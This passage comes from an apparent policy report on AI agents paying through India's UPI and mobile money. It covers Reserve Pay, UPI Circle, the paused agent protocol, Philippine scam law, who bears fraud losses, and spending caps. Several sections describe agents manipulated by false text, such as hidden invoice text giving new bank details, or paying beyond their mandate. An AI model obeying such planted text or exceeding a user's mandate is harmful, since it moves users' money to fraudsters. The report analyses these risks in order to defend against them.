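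Davidovic and Tourpe add that trading halts depend on regulated firms and central control, while an AI agent may work across several platforms, so that no single company can stop it. This is less of a problem in Kenya, where Safaricom runs nearly the whole mobile money market and could block requests itself. Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that attackers could target a switch for stopping payments, since triggering it would cause an outage. They prefer gradual measures that affect only part of the system.

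UPI's rules for busy hours already work this way. Banks hold back scheduled payments and automated requests while customers keep paying in shops. To do the same with AI agents, Safaricom would have to distinguish their payments from people's, but a payment an agent makes with its owner's PIN looks the same in M-PESA's records as one the owner makes.

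## India's plan to let AI agents pay through UPI

NPCI, which runs UPI, planned to launch common rules for payments by AI agents on 10 September 2026. Late in the evening on 9 September, it told the payment industry that the launch was on hold. The rules need approval from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, and in early December no launch date was known. But some AI agents can already pay through UPI under a private company's rules, and two pilots have used UPI features that a mobile money operator could partly copy. UPI payments come mainly from bank accounts, so none of this is direct evidence about mobile money.

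### From the first pilot to the pause

| Date | Event | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | Pilot on ChatGPT | A private test group |
| February 2026 | Pilot on Claude | A small group of users |
| 11 June 2026 | Pine Labs launches P3P | Customers of businesses that adopt it |
| 1 September 2026 | Reuters reports the Unified Agent Protocol | Nobody yet |
| 9 September 2026 | NPCI puts the launch on hold | Nobody yet |

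Razorpay, an Indian payment company, announced the first pilot with NPCI and OpenAI. In Razorpay's (2025) example, a user asks ChatGPT to order the ingredients for a Thai vegetable curry for four. The AI agent searches the catalogue of Bigbasket, an online grocer, shows some products and places the order after a single confirmation. The user doesn't have to enter a PIN or a one-time password, according to PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*.

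The Claude pilot worked in much the same way for food and groceries, which came from Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto (Razorpay, 2026). NPCI and its partners don't appear to have published how often the agents in either pilot ordered the wrong thing, or how many orders users disputed.

P3P needs less from the user. Pine Labs, which sells payment services to merchants, says the customer authorises once and the AI agent then "browses, selects, negotiates, and pays". The first business to use P3P was Gullak, which sells digital gold, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). Gullak's customers can tell an AI agent to buy gold when it reaches a target price. It is easy to check afterwards whether the gold reached that price. But if thousands of customers chose the same round number, their AI agents would all try to pay at once.

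The Unified Agent Protocol would have been a national version, open to AI agents from many companies. Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) cited three unnamed sources, who said the protocol would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Ten days later, Business Standard reported the pause, citing five unnamed people who mentioned user protection, liability when an AI agent "goes rogue" and the lack of enforceable guidelines. NPCI did not answer the newspaper's questions and has not publicly confirmed these reasons.

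NPCI did launch two AI products at the same festival in Mumbai, but they automate companies' internal work (Business Standard's *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (2026)). In November it set up a subsidiary for AI, blockchain and other technology, according to Reuters' *India's Payments Authority NPCI Forms Unit To Push into AI, Blockchain Tech* (2026). The subsidiary's remit is too broad to show whether the protocol is any closer to launch.

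The most informative sign since the pause is a speech by RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J., which the RBI published on 7 December. He said the answer was "not to resist greater autonomy" but to make sure that safeguards keep up with it. Banks should be able to establish what an AI agent may do, enforce those limits and let customers restrict or revoke its authority, according to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). This suggests that the RBI is still open to approving the protocol but wants changes first.

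No known order stops P3P or the pilots. If they continue while the national rules are on hold, each company decides for itself which AI agents to trust, so the pause may protect users less than it seems to.

### UPI Circle and Reserve Pay

Both pilots, and reportedly the new protocol, build on features that NPCI designed before it had rules for AI agents.

UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to somebody else. Under partial delegation, the other person starts each payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. Under full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to 5,000 rupees (about $53) each and 15,000 rupees a month. An account holder can name up to five people, and each of them can accept delegation from only one account holder, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024).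 Full delegation closely resembles Safaricom's Shiriki Pay. NPCI has since extended UPI Circle to connected devices and "software profiles" (Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI*). *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) lists AI agents among those that can receive authority to make payments.

Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for one merchant. The customer chooses an amount and enters a PIN, and the bank blocks that sum. The money stays in the account, but the customer can't spend it elsewhere. The merchant can then take several payments from it without another PIN until the money runs out or the block expires. The customer can also reserve money from a credit card or a credit line, according to NPCI's *Brand Guideline RESERVE PAY*.

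A Reserve Pay block is a mandate that limits the running total of charges. The GSMA's template for mobile money has no such limit. If a faulty program charged a Reserve Pay customer repeatedly, the charges would stop once the block was empty.

### One grocery order

Suppose Meera wants an AI agent to buy her groceries. She reserves 2,000 rupees with an online grocer, the example monthly amount in Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* documentation.

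| Step | PIN? | Reserved money left |
|---|---|---|
| Meera reserves 2,000 rupees with the grocer | Yes | 2,000 |
| She asks for a curry for four, and the AI agent fills a cart for 640 rupees | No | 2,000 |
| She confirms the cart in the chat | No | 2,000 |
| The grocer fulfils the order and takes 640 rupees | No | 1,360 |
| The next week, she confirms a second order for 850 rupees | No | 510 |
| She asks for a third order, for 700 rupees | Yes, because 510 is not enough | 510 |

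Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay* guide describes the merchant requesting each debit from the blocked money, so the requests come from the grocer, not Meera's AI agent. If a fraudster tricked the agent with a false merchant number, a common fraud, they still couldn't take the 2,000 rupees, because only the grocer can draw on them. A dishonest seller on a large marketplace would be harder to stop, because the marketplace can draw on the blocked money and the seller only has to win the order.

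Meera's confirmation in the chat protects her less than a PIN would, because her bank doesn't need her approval for each debit within the blocked amount. If the AI agent misunderstood her and placed an order she hadn't confirmed, the bank would presumably still pay for it from her blocked money.

She would also get little warning. Reserve Pay doesn't require a notice before each debit, unlike UPI Autopay, the older feature for recurring payments, according to Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*. Customers also can't cancel a block in their UPI app, according to the same page, and must ask the merchant to do it, even if they suspect that merchant. But Razorpay promised "instant consent revocation" in the Claude pilot. Both could be true if the merchant or the AI app offers its own cancel button, and payment companies such as Cashfree do give merchants a tool for releasing the money.

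### The most a user could lose

A single Reserve Pay block can hold up to 10,000 rupees, about $105, for up to 90 days. A user could therefore lose at most 10,000 rupees from one block, however many debits the merchant makes. The 90-day limit restricts how long the money is exposed, but an AI agent could still spend it all in the first ten minutes.

The total depends on how many blocks a user has. An October 2025 circular allows one active block per merchant, according to the summary in *NPCI Circulars*. Pine Labs says banks currently allow only one per user, but expects them to relax this limit.

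| Arrangement | Most the user could lose |
|---|---|
| One Reserve Pay block | 10,000 rupees |
| Reserve Pay blocks with five merchants, if banks allow it | 50,000 rupees |
| One UPI Circle delegation, over three months | 45,000 rupees |
| Five UPI Circle delegations, over three months | 225,000 rupees |

These figures are for a user who gets nothing of value, doesn't notice in time, and doesn't approve a new block when the old one runs out. Approving a new block would expose another 10,000 rupees. An ordinary mistake, such as buying the wrong brand of rice, would cost much less because the user would still get something of value.

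UPI Circle exposes more money than Reserve Pay, and perhaps to more recipients. NPCI's published limits for UPI Circle concern amounts, whereas a Reserve Pay block is tied to one merchant. It is unclear which limits applied in the Claude pilot. Razorpay described the pilot as running on Reserve Pay, but *NPCI, Anthropic test AI-driven shopping pilot using UPI payments* (Patil, 2026) reported that users could let the AI agent spend up to 15,000 rupees, which is UPI Circle's monthly limit.

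Apetrei, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Reserve Pay's 10,000-rupee limit and 90-day period could both change for AI agents.

### What a register of AI agents would show

The protocol would require AI agents to be verified and registered before they could use UPI (BW Businessworld's *India Eyes AI-powered UPI Payments As NPCI Develops Protocol For Agentic Transactions*). The agents could come from merchants' apps, payment companies or assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. UPI currently verifies a person and that person's phone. For an AI agent, it would also have to check that the software is legitimate, that the user has authorised it and how much it may spend.

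NPCI would check whether a payment request was genuine but would not see what the user was buying, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*. This is good for privacy and matches how UPI treats payments by people, but it also means NPCI could not spot a bad purchase.

| Question about a payment | Could the register help answer it? | Who else might know |
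|---|---|---|
| Is the AI agent registered? | Yes | |
| May it pay for this user? | Yes | The user's bank |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes | The user's bank |
| What did it buy? | No | The merchant |
| Did the user want that item? | No | The user |
| Did false text affect its choice? | No | Perhaps the AI company, from its logs |

Suppose Meera's AI agent reads a false claim that her usual rice is out of stock and orders a brand that costs 300 rupees more. The payment passes every check because the agent is registered, Meera has authorised it and the total is within her limit. Registration identifies the agent but doesn't establish whether it made a good decision.

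A register could also go out of date if a company replaces the model behind a registered AI agent. The new model might be easier to trick than its predecessor, as one Gemini model was in the AP2 tests. No published description specifies whether the company would then have to register again.

Registration could also let NPCI identify payments made by AI agents. NPCI could then slow those payments at busy times, which might prevent another outage like the one in 2025, and block a faulty AI agent at every bank at once. But a user could still give a PIN to unregistered software, and its payments would look like the user's own. Registration is therefore only a partial answer to Swaminathan's question about how a bank's monitoring could tell an authorised payment from one that an AI agent makes with a customer's real credentials but against the customer's wishes.

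### The case for not asking each time

Supporters mostly have small, repeated payments in mind. Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, expects utility bills and subscription renewals to be among the early uses because "the risk is low, friction is high" (*Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*, Business Standard, 2026). Seth (2026) adds in the opinion column *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* that elderly people, busy professionals and small business owners could benefit from having routine purchases handled for them.

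Razorpay, which sells the service, argues instead that blocking money in advance makes payment certain. It says merchants typically lose 10% of transactions to failed payments, though this is its own figure. It also says Reserve Pay works when banks are down, but each debit still has to reach the customer's bank, so a failure across all of UPI would presumably stop it.

Kamdar's low-risk examples are the ones that need AI least. UPI Autopay can already pay a subscription, and it notifies the user first. Pramod Mulani of the payment company Juspay sees more value in travel bookings, where an AI agent can compare dates, fares and airlines. He is probably right, but those choices also give the agent more ways to make mistakes, and a flight costs far more than a bag of rice. According to Apetrei, NPCI expects AI agents to move from groceries to sale offers and investments, so the argument that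 the risk is low may not hold for long.

### Errors, consent and liability

Even a small error rate would create many disputes. According to Seth's figures, UPI handled 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, or about 790 million a day. If AI agents made 1% of these payments and bought the wrong thing once in every 1,000, they would make about 7,900 wrong purchases a day. Seth gives the example of an agent picking a cheaper product than the one the user normally buys. The user might call this a mistake even though the merchant might consider it a valid order.

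Hindustan Times' *India must lead agentic payment regulation* (2026) asks who is liable if an AI agent books a flight and the airline charges twice. In it, Razorpay's Rahul Kothari reports that users don't really fear AI payments but "do fear losing control". He suggests requiring consent for payments above a certain value. This would help with expensive purchases such as flights, but not with a long series of small wrong ones.

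Swaminathan also asked in his speech whether a customer who lets an AI assistant analyse monthly spending has consented to it buying things or moving money. Most customers would surely say no, but an AI agent with access to both the records and the payment tool might not treat them as separate permissions. Payment Expert's *UPI agents could soon make payments on users' behalf* raises the question of how a bank can later prove that a customer agreed to a particular payment if the customer approved only a broad mandate. Garima Chaudhary of ThetaRay, which sells software for detecting financial crime, told the same site that payments by AI agents upset the assumptions about normal human behaviour that systems for catching money laundering rely on.

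Kamdar argues that a person or a regulated company must be held responsible, never the AI agent. The customer could be responsible if their mandate was too vague, while the regulated company behind the agent could pay if the agent went beyond a clear mandate (Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026)). Rishi Chhabra, who runs Visa's business in India, said on the same panel that existing rules "were defined in a human world" and would have to change.

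Neither of Kamdar's rules covers the most awkward case, in which false text leads Meera's AI agent to buy the more expensive rice. Her mandate was clear and the AI agent stayed within it, so the rules do not determine who should pay the extra 300 rupees. NPCI reportedly plans its own liability framework but has not published it.

### What a mobile money operator could copy

Reserve Pay is probably the most useful part of the plan, and a mobile money operator might find it easier to build than NPCI did. NPCI has to persuade each bank and payment app to support it, and Pine Labs' list still showed PhonePe and Google Pay as "coming soon." Safaricom records every M-PESA balance itself, so it could block 1,000 shillings for one merchant without asking any bank. It could also improve on Reserve Pay by letting customers cancel a block from the text menu, which would work on any phone.

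Money would be safer while blocked than after an ordinary payment. It stays in the payer's account, and whatever the merchant doesn't take becomes available again when the block expires, whereas completed M-PESA payments are hard to reverse.

A mobile money operator could also register AI agents, but only for its own accounts. UPI connects many banks and apps through one central operator, so a single register could cover all of them, and the RBI could require banks to use it. Mobile money usually has no equivalent central operator. In Kenya, Safaricom's register would cover nearly all users. In Uganda, MTN and Airtel would need to agree on a shared register or each keep their own. If they kept separate registers, an AI agent blocked by one might keep transacting through the other.

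The Indian limits would need to be lower for mobile money. A block of 10,000 rupees is about six times the average mobile money transaction, and someone who relies on a single mobile money account may not be able to lock up even a week's grocery money. Banks in India can reserve a credit line instead, which leaves the customer's cash available. A mobile money operator could do the same with an overdraft such as Fuliza, but then a misled AI agent would leave its user in debt.

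## The Philippine scam law and the question of who bears the loss

The Philippines has a detailed law on scam losses that covers both banks and mobile money. Providers can freeze a disputed payment for up to 30 days and must repay the customer if their own controls were inadequate. But the law defines social engineering as tricking people out of passwords and similar details. Customers therefore have a weaker claim if a fraudster talked them into sending money, and an uncertain one if the fraudster manipulated their AI agent into sending it. In Kenya, customers bear most such losses. The UK's rules provide refunds to many deceived customers, but they assume that the fraudster deceived a person.

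### What Republic Act 12010 prohibits

The Philippines' Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act (*Republic Act No. 12010*) took effect on 13 August 2024. It covers bank accounts, credit cards and e-wallets.

| Offence | What it covers | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Money muling | Using, lending, renting, buying or selling an account to move money known to come from crime, or recruiting others to do so | 6–8 years |
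| False or traded accounts | Opening an account in an invented name or with someone else's identity, or buying or selling one | 4–6 years |
| Social engineering | Obtaining someone's account details by deception and so gaining unauthorised control of the account | 10–12 years, or 12–14 if the victim is a senior citizen |
| Economic sabotage | Muling or social engineering by three or more people, against three or more people, with a mass mailer or through human trafficking | Life |

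Courts can also impose fines, with or without prison. For the second offence, prosecutors don't have to show that stolen money passed through the account. A similar rule in Kenya would suit a case like the Fuliza fraud, where the group allegedly opened thousands of accounts using other people's identities.

One fraudster directing a team of AI agents could commit economic sabotage under the Act by scamming three victims or by using a mass mailer, even though the agents would not count toward a group of three people. The Act defines a mass mailer as software that sends a message to 50 or more recipients.

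The Act defines social engineering more narrowly than everyday usage does. The fraudster has to obtain "sensitive identifying information", such as a password, and gain unauthorised access as a result. Someone who persuades a victim to enter their own PIN and send money does neither. Prosecutors can still charge that person under the general criminal law, but the victim will find it harder to claim against the provider, because the Act's repayment rule covers losses from the offences listed in the Act.

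### How providers hold disputed money

The central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP), set out the procedure in Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1215* (2025):

1. The customer complains through the provider's 24-hour fraud channel, or the provider's own monitoring flags the payment.
2. The sender's provider traces the money and asks every provider that received some of it to hold it for up to five days.
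3. The customer normally submits a sworn complaint, a police report or other evidence within those five days.
4. If the payment still looks suspicious, the providers can hold the money for up to 25 more days while they investigate together. Bank secrecy and data privacy laws don't block this exchange of information.
5. The money goes back to the sender if the evidence reasonably points to fraud or the recipient gives up any claim to it. Otherwise the recipient gets it.

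A provider can hold a payment if it is unusual for the customer, has no clear economic purpose, appears to come from crime or involves social engineering. These grounds are broad enough to include authorised payment fraud, but they could also cover honest payments by an AI agent that pays at unusual hours.

Providers have good reason to hold more money than they should. If a provider fails to hold money when the rules require it, it must repay the customer's loss. It faces administrative penalties for holding money improperly, but following the procedure protects it from liability. A trader with a single e-wallet could lose access to a week's takings for a month because a customer disputed the payment. The Act punishes malicious reports with one to five years in prison, but an honest mistake can also freeze the money.

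The procedure does not cover typing errors. If an AI agent copies a phone number wrongly and no fraudster is involved, the payment is probably an "erroneous transaction", which falls under separate rules. The user's rights after an AI agent sends money to the wrong number could therefore depend on whether someone planted that number.

The circular gave providers a year to build a shared system for tracing payments. BSP Deputy Governor Mamerto Tangonan said that providers could already reverse fraudulent payments between themselves, but that a common procedure would be better (Cigaral, *BSP eyes protocol to reverse fraudulent transactions*).

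### When a provider must repay

Section 6 of the Act contains two rules that can conflict. A provider that the BSP has found compliant with its security requirements is not liable for losses from the listed offences. But a provider must repay customers if it lacked adequate controls or failed to exercise "the highest degree of diligence". The customer doesn't need to wait for a conviction in either case. Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *BSP Memorandum No. M-2024-029* (2024) repeats both rules without explaining what happens when a provider has compliant systems but handles one customer's case carelessly.

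Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1213* (2025) lists the required controls, which include checking the recipient's identity, monitoring for unusually rapid payments, and letting customers set their own limits and revoke other companies' access to their accounts. A customer who lost money because one of these controls was missing would have a good argument for repayment.

The circular requires providers to keep "unauthorized scripts or automation tools" out of customers' accounts, and gives screen scraping and browser automation as examples. An AI agent that logs in to an e-wallet and works through its screens looks very much like what providers must block. If the agent lost money, the provider could argue that the customer had used a forbidden tool, and the customer could reply that the provider should have detected it. The circular defines scripts and browser automation but leaves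 open whether the customer's permission makes them authorised.

When a customer disputes a payment as unauthorised, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *M-2024-030* (2024) tells providers to consider what the customer did before, during and after the payment, what the provider did or failed to do, and whether the provider broke any rules. During the investigation, the provider may credit the disputed sum to the customer's account, but the customer can't withdraw it, so someone who has lost their only savings still couldn't use the money to buy groceries.

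In practice, customers who gave away a code often bear the loss. *'Smishing' Scam Victims Seeking Answers, Accountability* (Baluis, 2026) describes an elderly man who entered a one-time password after receiving a fake message in his bank's usual text thread. The fraudsters charged almost 250,000 pesos (over $4,000) to his credit card, and the bank ruled the charges valid because he had supplied the password. Obtaining a password by deception counts as social engineering under the Act, so the law would probably treat the payment as the result of a crime, but the bank treated it as the customer's own. Customers can take such disputes to the BSP for mediation and then a ruling, but many victims find the process too long.

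Providers can't disclaim all liability for customers' losses in their contracts. The BSP has told banks that such disclaimers break its rules on fair treatment, Rappler reported.

### Enforcement and losses since 2024

There is not yet good evidence on whether the law has reduced losses. BusinessWorld's *Social engineering is top cyberthreat for PHL banks* (2026) reports that the BSP gave banks until 25 June 2026 to update their fraud systems and warned that it could suspend the licences of those that did not. Figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore mostly describe the period before the controls became compulsory.

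| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses reported by supervised institutions | 5.67 billion pesos in 2023 | 5.82 billion pesos in 2024 |
| Reports of crimes and losses | 40,572 in 2023 | 40,780 in 2024 |
| Complaints of all kinds to the BSP | 70,112 in 2024 | Over 120,000 in 2025 |
| Adults who met a scam attempt | 77% in 2025 | 84% in 2026 |

The figures for losses and crime reports come from BusinessWorld. The complaint figures come from *Consumer complaints flood central bank in 2025* (Ta-Asan, 2026) and include disputes unrelated to fraud. The last row comes from a survey of 1,160 people described in *84% of PH adults encountered scams in past year* (Quiambao, 2026). The survey counts scam attempts, which could rise even while the law was preventing losses.

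Social engineering, account takeover and identity theft made up 76% of fraud losses in the first half of 2025, according to BusinessWorld. *Social engineering drives 39% of PH banking fraud* (Quiambao, 2026) cites industry data showing that social engineering accounted for 36% of losses by October 2026. The first figure combines three categories and the second appears to cover only one, so the difference doesn't mean that the problem halved.

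Two changes in July 2026 should make enforcement easier. The BSP and the Department of Justice agreed on how prosecutors can request account data for scam cases, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP gives DOJ access to financial data for scam investigations* (2026). Providers also had to start reporting to the BSP on the money they freeze, as DivinaLaw's *BSP Memorandum No. M 2026 029* (2026) explains. Those reports could show how much money providers froze in time and how much went back to victims, but the BSP doesn't appear to have published any totals.

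### Unauthorised payments and authorised payment fraud

A payment is unauthorised if the account holder did not consent to it, as when a thief uses a stolen PIN. In authorised payment fraud, the account holder is tricked into approving the payment. Customers generally have stronger rights when a payment is unauthorised. Before the Philippine rules, a consumer group asked the BSP to create a way for social engineering victims to seek reimbursement (Pulta, 2024, *Group lauds signing of anti-financing account scamming law*). The rules gave victims holds and investigations, but no automatic refund.

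AI agents add several cases that fall on or near the line between the two.

| What happens | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A fraudster tricks an AI agent into revealing the PIN, then uses it | Unauthorised, though the provider may blame the user for sharing the PIN |
| An AI agent pays more than its mandate allows | Probably unauthorised |
| An AI agent pays a recipient the mandate excludes | Probably unauthorised |
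| A deceived AI agent pays a fraudster within the mandate | Unsettled |
| An AI agent mistypes a number without anyone deceiving it | Error |

The fourth case is difficult because the user consented to the mandate but never saw the payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 analysis from a British security think tank, gives the example of a small business whose AI agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays it without the owner clicking on or approving anything that day.

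UK law lets people consent to payments in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one. The owner can reply that permission to pay invoices did not include permission to follow a fraudster's instructions. If the bank wins, the owner can try to claim under the reimbursement scheme for authorised payment fraud, but that scheme covers scams that "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated software. RUSI concludes that the payment may fall outside both the protections for unauthorised payments and the reimbursement scheme.

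Philippine rules raise a similar problem. Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a natural or juridical person initiates "without the actual or imputed knowledge and consent of the sender". An AI agent is neither kind of person, so a court would have to decide who initiated the payment. If it was the user, the payment can hardly be unauthorised. If it was the fraudster, acting through the agent, the court would still have to decide whether the user's mandate to the agent implied consent.

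The Supreme Court of the Philippines found the bank BDO negligent for allowing withdrawals by a customer's representative whose written authority did not cover them. It also rejected the argument that the customer was partly at fault for using a representative. By analogy, a provider that lets an AI agent exceed its mandate should bear the loss. The analogy is weaker when the agent stays within its mandate, since BDO could have checked the representative's written authority.

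The wording of the mandate may therefore determine who bears the loss. A payment to a fraudster's number falls outside a mandate that lists three suppliers and their numbers, but within one that permits payments of up to 10,000 shillings to any supplier. A signed mandate like those AP2 uses would prove which terms the user agreed to, but not whether the user accepted the risk that someone would deceive the AI agent.

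### Rules in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and the UK

Kenya's National Payment System Act of 2011 and its 2014 regulations license mobile money operators and require them to handle complaints. They don't create a scheme for repaying deceived customers, so M-PESA's own terms matter more. Those terms bind customers to every payment made with their PIN, but barely address payments that an AI agent makes under a broad mandate without the PIN.

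Kenya's AI bill gives customers no rights until Parliament passes it. Even a strict AI law would not necessarily help victims, because fines on AI companies go to the state. The law would also need to let customers claim their losses.

Ghana's Payment Systems and Services Act and Nigeria's central bank regulations on consumer protection both date from 2019, before AI agents could make payments. In both countries, a customer complains first to the provider and can then go to the central bank. Under the general rules, it is unclear whether a deceived AI agent's payment counts as the customer's own. Either central bank could probably answer this with a circular, as the BSP did with its procedure for holding money, instead of waiting for a new law.

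The UK goes further for victims of authorised payment fraud. Since October 2024, payment providers have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses, and the sender's and recipient's providers split the cost equally. At its launch, the scheme covered up to £85,000 per claim. Providers could refuse grossly negligent customers and deduct up to £100 from each claim, except where the customer was vulnerable.

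That deduction would make the UK scheme nearly useless for mobile money. The average transaction is about $17, so a provider that deducted the full £100 would repay nothing on most claims. A country copying the scheme would need to deduct much less, or deduct a percentage of the loss instead.

### One payment of 8,000 shillings

Suppose Wanjiku, the shopkeeper in Nakuru, has given an AI agent a mandate to pay any supplier up to 10,000 shillings. A fraudster sends a false invoice for flour, and the agent pays 8,000 shillings (about $62) to the fraudster's number. Wanjiku notices three hours later. The table applies each country's rules as if the payment had happened there.

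| Country | Likely result | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | She bears the loss unless Safaricom reverses the payment before the fraudster spends it | Whether the terms make her responsible for an AI agent's payment without a PIN |
| Ghana and Nigeria | She complains to the provider, then to the central bank, with no certain refund | Whether the mandate counts as consent to this payment |
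| Philippines | Providers hold whatever remains and return it if the evidence points to fraud | Whether she can claim the rest from a provider |
| UK | She has two possible routes to a refund, but the scheme's deduction could reduce it to nothing | Whether she authorised the payment, and whether a scam on software is a scam on a consumer |

How much Wanjiku can recover under the Philippine law depends heavily on timing. If the fraudster has withdrawn 5,000 shillings in cash and moved 3,000 to a second account, the providers can hold only the 3,000. Wanjiku then has five days to produce a sworn complaint or other evidence, and she could lose a day's trade doing so. If the investigation supports her, she gets the 3,000 back.

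To recover the other 5,000, she would have to show that a provider broke its duties, for example by ignoring an alert about the recipient's account or by not acting on her complaint. She would also have to link her loss to an offence in the Act. Social engineering is a poor fit because nobody obtained her password. Money muling might qualify if the fraudster used someone else's account, but it is unclear whether her loss arises from the muling or from the lie that came before it.

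### Who should bear the loss

The fraudster should pay for the loss but usually doesn't. Interpol's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) reports that police in 16 countries recovered $4.3 million in an operation against scams linked to over $45 million in losses, less than a tenth of the amount lost. Four other parties could bear the rest.

**The user** chose the AI agent and wrote the mandate. If refunds were certain, people might choose the cheapest AI agent and set loose limits. Some might also fake a scam. Wanjiku could send her own AI agent a false invoice, let it pay a friend and claim the money back. The evidence would look the same as in a real scam.

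The worry about carelessness applies more to setting up a mandate than to the payment. Wanjiku was serving customers when the AI agent paid, so she had no chance to be careful. She also can't judge how easily false text can manipulate a given model. A provider could leave her with 10% of the loss, or 800 shillings, and refuse claims from users who ignored a clear warning. That would keep some incentive to be careful without ruining anyone.

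The UK's experience doesn't settle how refunds affect customers' behaviour. Which? reports that UK victims of unauthorised fraud are almost always reimbursed. In 2025 the number of cases rose by 11%, while the amount stolen fell by 5%. One explanation Which? offers is that fraudsters switched to smaller payments to avoid detection, which doesn't depend on customers being careless.

**The recipient's provider** let the fraudster open or use an account and is best placed to freeze it. Making it pay would give it a reason to look harder for mule accounts. But these accounts often look ordinary, and a provider that feared the cost might turn away customers with weak identity documents, many of whom are poor. In Kenya, it matters less which provider is liable, because Safaricom usually runs both the sender's and the recipient's accounts and would then bear the whole loss even if it were split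 between the two providers.

**The AI company** can do the most to make the AI agent resist deception, and models differed widely in the shopping tests, which suggests that pressure to improve would help. But it is hard to decide which company that is, because one firm may have trained the model, another built the app and an unpaid programmer written the connector to M-PESA. The company may also be abroad, and it probably holds the logs showing what the AI agent read. Under Philippine rules, third parties involved in a payment can be liable if they neglect their duties, but it is uncertain whether this covers a company that supplies only the model.

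**The payment provider** is the company the customer can reach. It sets the limits, checks the recipient's name and can spread losses over millions of payments. Ta-Asan (2026) reports in *Banks should shoulder more losses from digital scams* that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little argues banks should bear more of the losses that result from weaknesses in their own controls. This is fair when a control was missing, but harder to justify when every control worked, because the provider saw only a valid mandate and an ordinary sum, not the false invoice.

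There is still a practical case for making the provider repay first and then recover the money from the AI company if the agent was at fault. Safaricom could negotiate with a foreign AI company, or refuse to connect its products, while Wanjiku could hardly sue one over $62. But this works only if the provider knows which agent made the payment. If Wanjiku had given her agent her PIN, Safaricom would have no company to pursue.

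Providers would pass some of the cost on to customers. Suppose AI agents make $17 payments and fraudsters obtain one in every 2,000 of them. Full refunds would cost a little under one cent per agent payment. If agents made 1% of all payments and the provider spread the cost over everyone, refunds would add less than a hundredth of a cent to each payment. If fraudsters obtained one in every 100 agent payments instead, refunds would cost 17 cents per agent payment, and investigating claims could easily cost more than the refunds.

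The amounts may be small, but customers with basic phones would pay for the losses of people who own smartphones and use AI agents. An operator could avoid this by charging the cost only to payments made by AI agents. People who use agents would then pay for their own protection, and a service that often lost money would become visibly more expensive.

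## Safeguards, checked against the cases

Operators can try to keep losses small, so that it matters less who bears them. A spending cap does this most reliably, because it works even when nobody knows why the AI agent went wrong. A list of approved payees would stop most payments to fraudsters, but it would also keep the AI agent from shopping anywhere new. Neither control would affect the prices that AI sellers set. Operators already use several such controls for human customers, and researchers have applied a few to AI agents in laboratory tests. No known tests have involved AI agents paying from mobile money accounts.

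### The most one user could lose

Suppose a user gives an AI agent a mandate with a spending cap, and the operator enforces the cap. The user's loss can't exceed the smaller of these two amounts:

- available balance + overdraft
- cap per period × periods until cancellation

The available balance includes any money that arrives before the user cancels. A period counts in full once it starts, because the AI agent could spend the whole cap in the first minute. The bound leaves out overdraft fees and assumes the user gets nothing of value for the money.

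Suppose a user has a weekly grocery mandate of 3,000 shillings (about $23). She has 4,000 shillings in her account and an unused Fuliza overdraft of 5,000.

| When she cancels | Cap × weeks begun | Balance plus overdraft | Most she could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one day | 3,000 × 1 = 3,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| After 30 days, with no money coming in | 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| After 30 days, with 10,000 coming in | 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 | 19,000 | 15,000 |
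| After 30 days, with no money coming in and Fuliza off | 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

In the table, each week starts with the first bad payment. If the cap resets every Monday instead, an AI agent could spend 3,000 shillings on Sunday night and another 3,000 on Monday morning, making the one-day bound 6,000 shillings.

When money keeps coming in, cancelling after a day instead of a month lowers the bound by 12,000 shillings. Halving the cap lowers it by only 7,500. Caps also block some honest payments, such as when a family needs 4,500 shillings of groceries for a holiday.

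The bound covers one mandate, so a user with three mandates has to add up the caps. If the AI agent has the user's PIN, no mandate cap applies, and M-PESA's daily limit of 500,000 shillings applies instead. For most users, only the balance and the overdraft would then limit the loss.

An operator can also limit the balance an AI agent can reach. In June 2026, WeChat Pay, one of China's two big payment apps, launched an "AI card" that works as a separate small wallet for AI payments, with its own limit, according to 新华网's *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (2026).

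### One flaw shared by 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people have the same grocery mandate and use the same AI agent, and a fraudster finds a false message that works on every copy. If they all have enough money, the loss could reach 300 million shillings (about $2.3 million) in one day and 1.5 billion within 30 days. By comparison, the men accused of the Fuliza fraud allegedly took 450 million shillings in six months.

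The average loss can hide this danger. If each of the 100,000 AI agents had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given week, about 1,000 users would lose up to 3 million shillings in total. If there were instead a 1% chance that all the agents failed together, the average weekly loss would still be 3 million, but the loss in a bad week would be 300 million. An operator that had set aside 3 million for refunds would then have 1% of what it needed.

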